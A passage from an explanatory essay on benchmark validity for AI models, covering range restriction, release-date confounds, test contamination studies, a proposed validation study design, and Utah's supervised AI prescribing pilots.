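If the correlation is 0.7 when scores have a spread of 12 points, it drops to 0.10 when the spread shrinks to 1.2. Noise in the test, which is as large as the remaining spread, lowers it further to about 0.07. A study would need some 1,600 models to distinguish that from zero. So finding no relation between GSM8K and legal work among this year's leading models would not refute the inference, and would show only that a buyer can't use GSM8K to choose among them.

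### Release dates

Range restriction hides real relations, and release dates create false ones. In this invented example, two models come out in each of three periods.

| Period | Model A: beginner, expert | Model B: beginner, expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 60%, 7% | 62%, 5% |
| Middle | 80%, 22% | 82%, 20% |
| Late | 95%, 42% | 97%, 40% |

Across all six models, beginner and expert scores correlate at 0.98. But within every period, the model with the higher beginner score has the lower expert score. Subtracting each period's average from that period's scores changes the correlation to −1.

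Counting correctly ordered pairs also hides the problem. Six models make 15 pairs. The beginner score picks the better expert in all 12 pairs from different periods but in none of the 3 pairs from the same period, so it orders 80% of the pairs correctly. Song and colleagues' hundred short questions did about as well, but that result doesn't show how well the questions would separate two models released in the same month.

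### Practice and contamination

Scores also differ because some models have had more training on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. Newer models trained with the same amount of computing power scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. These differences disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

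As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the extra training to copies of the older models only, which produced much the same gap. They then removed the gap by training both sets of models. None of the training used the test questions. They regard such training as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it meant that a 19-point lead on school mathematics was not evidence of a deeper advantage.

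Those models are long out of date. The newer evidence concerns true contamination, and some of it is blatant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four Chinese base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a new question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the answers. It reproduced 80% of GSM8K and 96% of HumanEval, including a typo in one HumanEval problem. DeepSeek's base model reproduced under 1% of GSM8K and 9% of HumanEval.

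When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91 to 17, and its average over 20 benchmarks went from first of the four models to last. The 17 is far too low as an estimate of ability. ERNIE earned it on the roughly 20% of questions it had not reproduced, so it got about 86% of those questions right, compared with 92% of the ones it had reproduced. By this estimate, the leak added about five points. It may have added more, because a question can be in a model's training data even if the model doesn't reproduce it word for word.

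Estimates for other tests are similar. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found signs of contamination in 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions and estimated that it raised scores by 3 to 5 points, depending on the subject. Five points matter little when models' scores range from 0% to 70%, but they exceed the gaps between leading models on a saturated test. The gain may also differ between models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test questions to training data, including one where larger models made more use of the leaked questions, so the effect of contamination can be mistaken for a benefit of size.

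Tests of professional work can leak into training data too. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains slightly changed versions of 89 existing coding tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 84% on the originals to 68% on the changed tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 76% to 63%. The changed tasks may simply be harder, and Kimi still scored higher than DeepSeek. Other results are stronger evidence of leakage. When asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonising a melody, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. While solving 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench, it stated hidden requirements in 9, and its predecessor did so in 1. If a developer's training data contain both the beginner test and the professional one, its models will score well on both, and the correlation will look like evidence that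 the first predicts the second.

Some evidence suggests that contamination has little effect on overall rankings. Zhu cites a separate analysis in which removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. That ranking combines many tests and many release dates, so the result is weak evidence about any single beginner test.

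### Failing and passing

Failing a beginner test seems to be stronger evidence about a model's expert ability than passing one. Suppose one in five models can do a certain expert job, and that 98% of the capable models and 60% of the others pass the beginner test. A pass then raises the chance that a model can do the job from 20% to 29%, whereas a failure lowers it to about 1%. If the test saturates, so that 95% of the incapable models also pass, a pass leaves the chance at about 20%.

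This reasoning assumes that capable models almost never fail beginner tests (the 98% figure). The assumption is doubtful for people, since "super lawyers" have failed a simulated bar exam. Models can also fail for lack of practice. Many of the older models in the 2024 study scored no better than guessing until extra training raised their scores by ten points or more. They were unfamiliar with the kind of question, so their first scores badly understated what they could learn to do with modest further training. In 2025, the best models also failed half of AISI's apprentice tasks, while one of them completed an expert task.

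Failing a beginner test is strong evidence against expert ability if the failure persists after practice and the expert job clearly needs the skill tested. Leading models now rarely fail beginner tests, so this rule is useful only for screening small, cheap models.

### A study that could settle the ranking question

The ranking question is the one that buyers ask most often, and an ordinary research budget could settle it for a given field. The study would go like this:

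1. Write new beginner questions, hard enough that current models do not all score near the maximum. Score the models and publish the results before anyone has seen their professional work.
2. Use about 30 models released within a few months of one another.
3. Give every model the same 50 professional tasks, written after the models came out.
4. Have experienced professionals who wrote neither test judge the products without knowing who or what made them.
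5. Include work on the same tasks by practising professionals, and have those professionals sit the beginner test as well.
6. State in advance which correlation would count as a yes.

The number of models tested matters most. Suppose the threshold is a correlation of 0.5. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval would lie entirely above the threshold if the observed correlation were above 0.73, and entirely below it if the correlation were below 0.17. Anything in between would be inconclusive. With ten models the limits are 0.86 and −0.19, so almost any plausible result would be inconclusive.

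The evidence also has to come from different models, not different settings of the same model. In Zhu's analysis, adjusting for release date lowered the main factor's share by 24.1 points when each model was counted once, compared with 14.9 points when each setting was counted separately.

Finding 30 separate models released within a few months would mean including small and cheap ones. That widens the range of scores, which helps, but it also makes the question easier, since telling a flagship from a budget model is simpler than choosing between two flagships. The judging is feasible, since 30 models, 50 tasks and two judges per product make 3,000 judgements, or about 1,500 hours at half an hour each. The fifth step would also answer the level question for people and models whose beginner scores overlap.

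Existing studies each meet some of the conditions.

| Condition | A study that meets it | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner questions among the predictors | Song and colleagues, who included HumanEval | Professionals' judgement of the work |
| One release window | *Legal Research Bench*, with 13 models from February to June 2026 | Enough models |
| Blind judging and a human baseline | METR's study of maintainers | More than five models |
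| Many models, thresholds fixed in advance | Zhu, with 96 configurations | Any judge outside the leaderboard |

METR's study comes closest on the hardest conditions, but its predictor was SWE-bench Verified, which is well above beginner level.

### What benchmark builders report

Few benchmark builders collect this kind of evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 reviewers examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The reviewers counted generously, accepting authors' suggestions that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the other papers could not tell whether one model's lead was due to chance. A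 human baseline appeared in 32.4% of the papers, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

These figures are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They also predate this year's professional benchmarks, some of which report much more. *Legal Research Bench*, for instance, gives how often attorneys agreed with one another.

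The audit includes the AIME as an example of an exam that suits people but can be a poor test of models. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model that does well on those numbers may still fail on larger ones, as many have. A test can also measure something other than what it is meant to measure. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, follow rankings on reasoning tests more closely than rankings on other bias tests.

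### Supervised practice

An employer or regulator can also skip the prediction and watch a system work under supervision, as hospitals do with new doctors. Utah began such a trial on 5 October 2026, when it allowed an app from the start-up Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The app scores photographs of the patient's face, considers them alongside a medical questionnaire, and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 afterwards, and then checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

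The state has also set a threshold in advance. Nolla can move to the next stage only if the app agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and never misses a "hard stop", a case in which it should have sent an unsuitable patient to a physician. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the agreement by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists these conditions.

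A test of 100 cases can catch a poor system but is too small to measure a good one precisely. Nolla's own tests found more than 96% agreement with doctors, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If the true rate is 96%, the app has a 79% chance of agreeing with doctors on at least 95 of 100 cases, compared with about 10% if the true rate is 91%. The rule on hard stops is weaker than it looks because it depends on how many patients have one. If five of the first 100 do, a system that misses 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of missing none.

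Utah's earlier pilot shows why the state should not rely on a company's own tests. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Agreement was lower during five months of supervised practice. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and 69% of its decisions to refer a case to a human, or about 85% of all its decisions. The comparison is loose, since urgent care and renewals are different work, and the referrals that physicians disagreed with were merely overcautious. But a buyer relying on the company's test would have expected far fewer disagreements.

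Whether 85% is good depends on how often two physicians would agree. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy expects companies to publish the AI's rate of disagreement with physicians and, as a human baseline, a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. Most benchmarks lack such a baseline.

Supervised practice can also miss errors. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a question it had failed to ask. The British volunteers who consulted chatbots often left out important details, and some acne patients will presumably do the same. The results also apply only to the work and the system that physicians supervised. Results from 500 acne patients provide little evidence about pills, let alone other diseases. Michelle Mello of Stanford, in commentary on the Doctronic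 pilot quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. If Nolla installed a new model after its 500th patient, the results from the first 500 would describe a system no longer in use.
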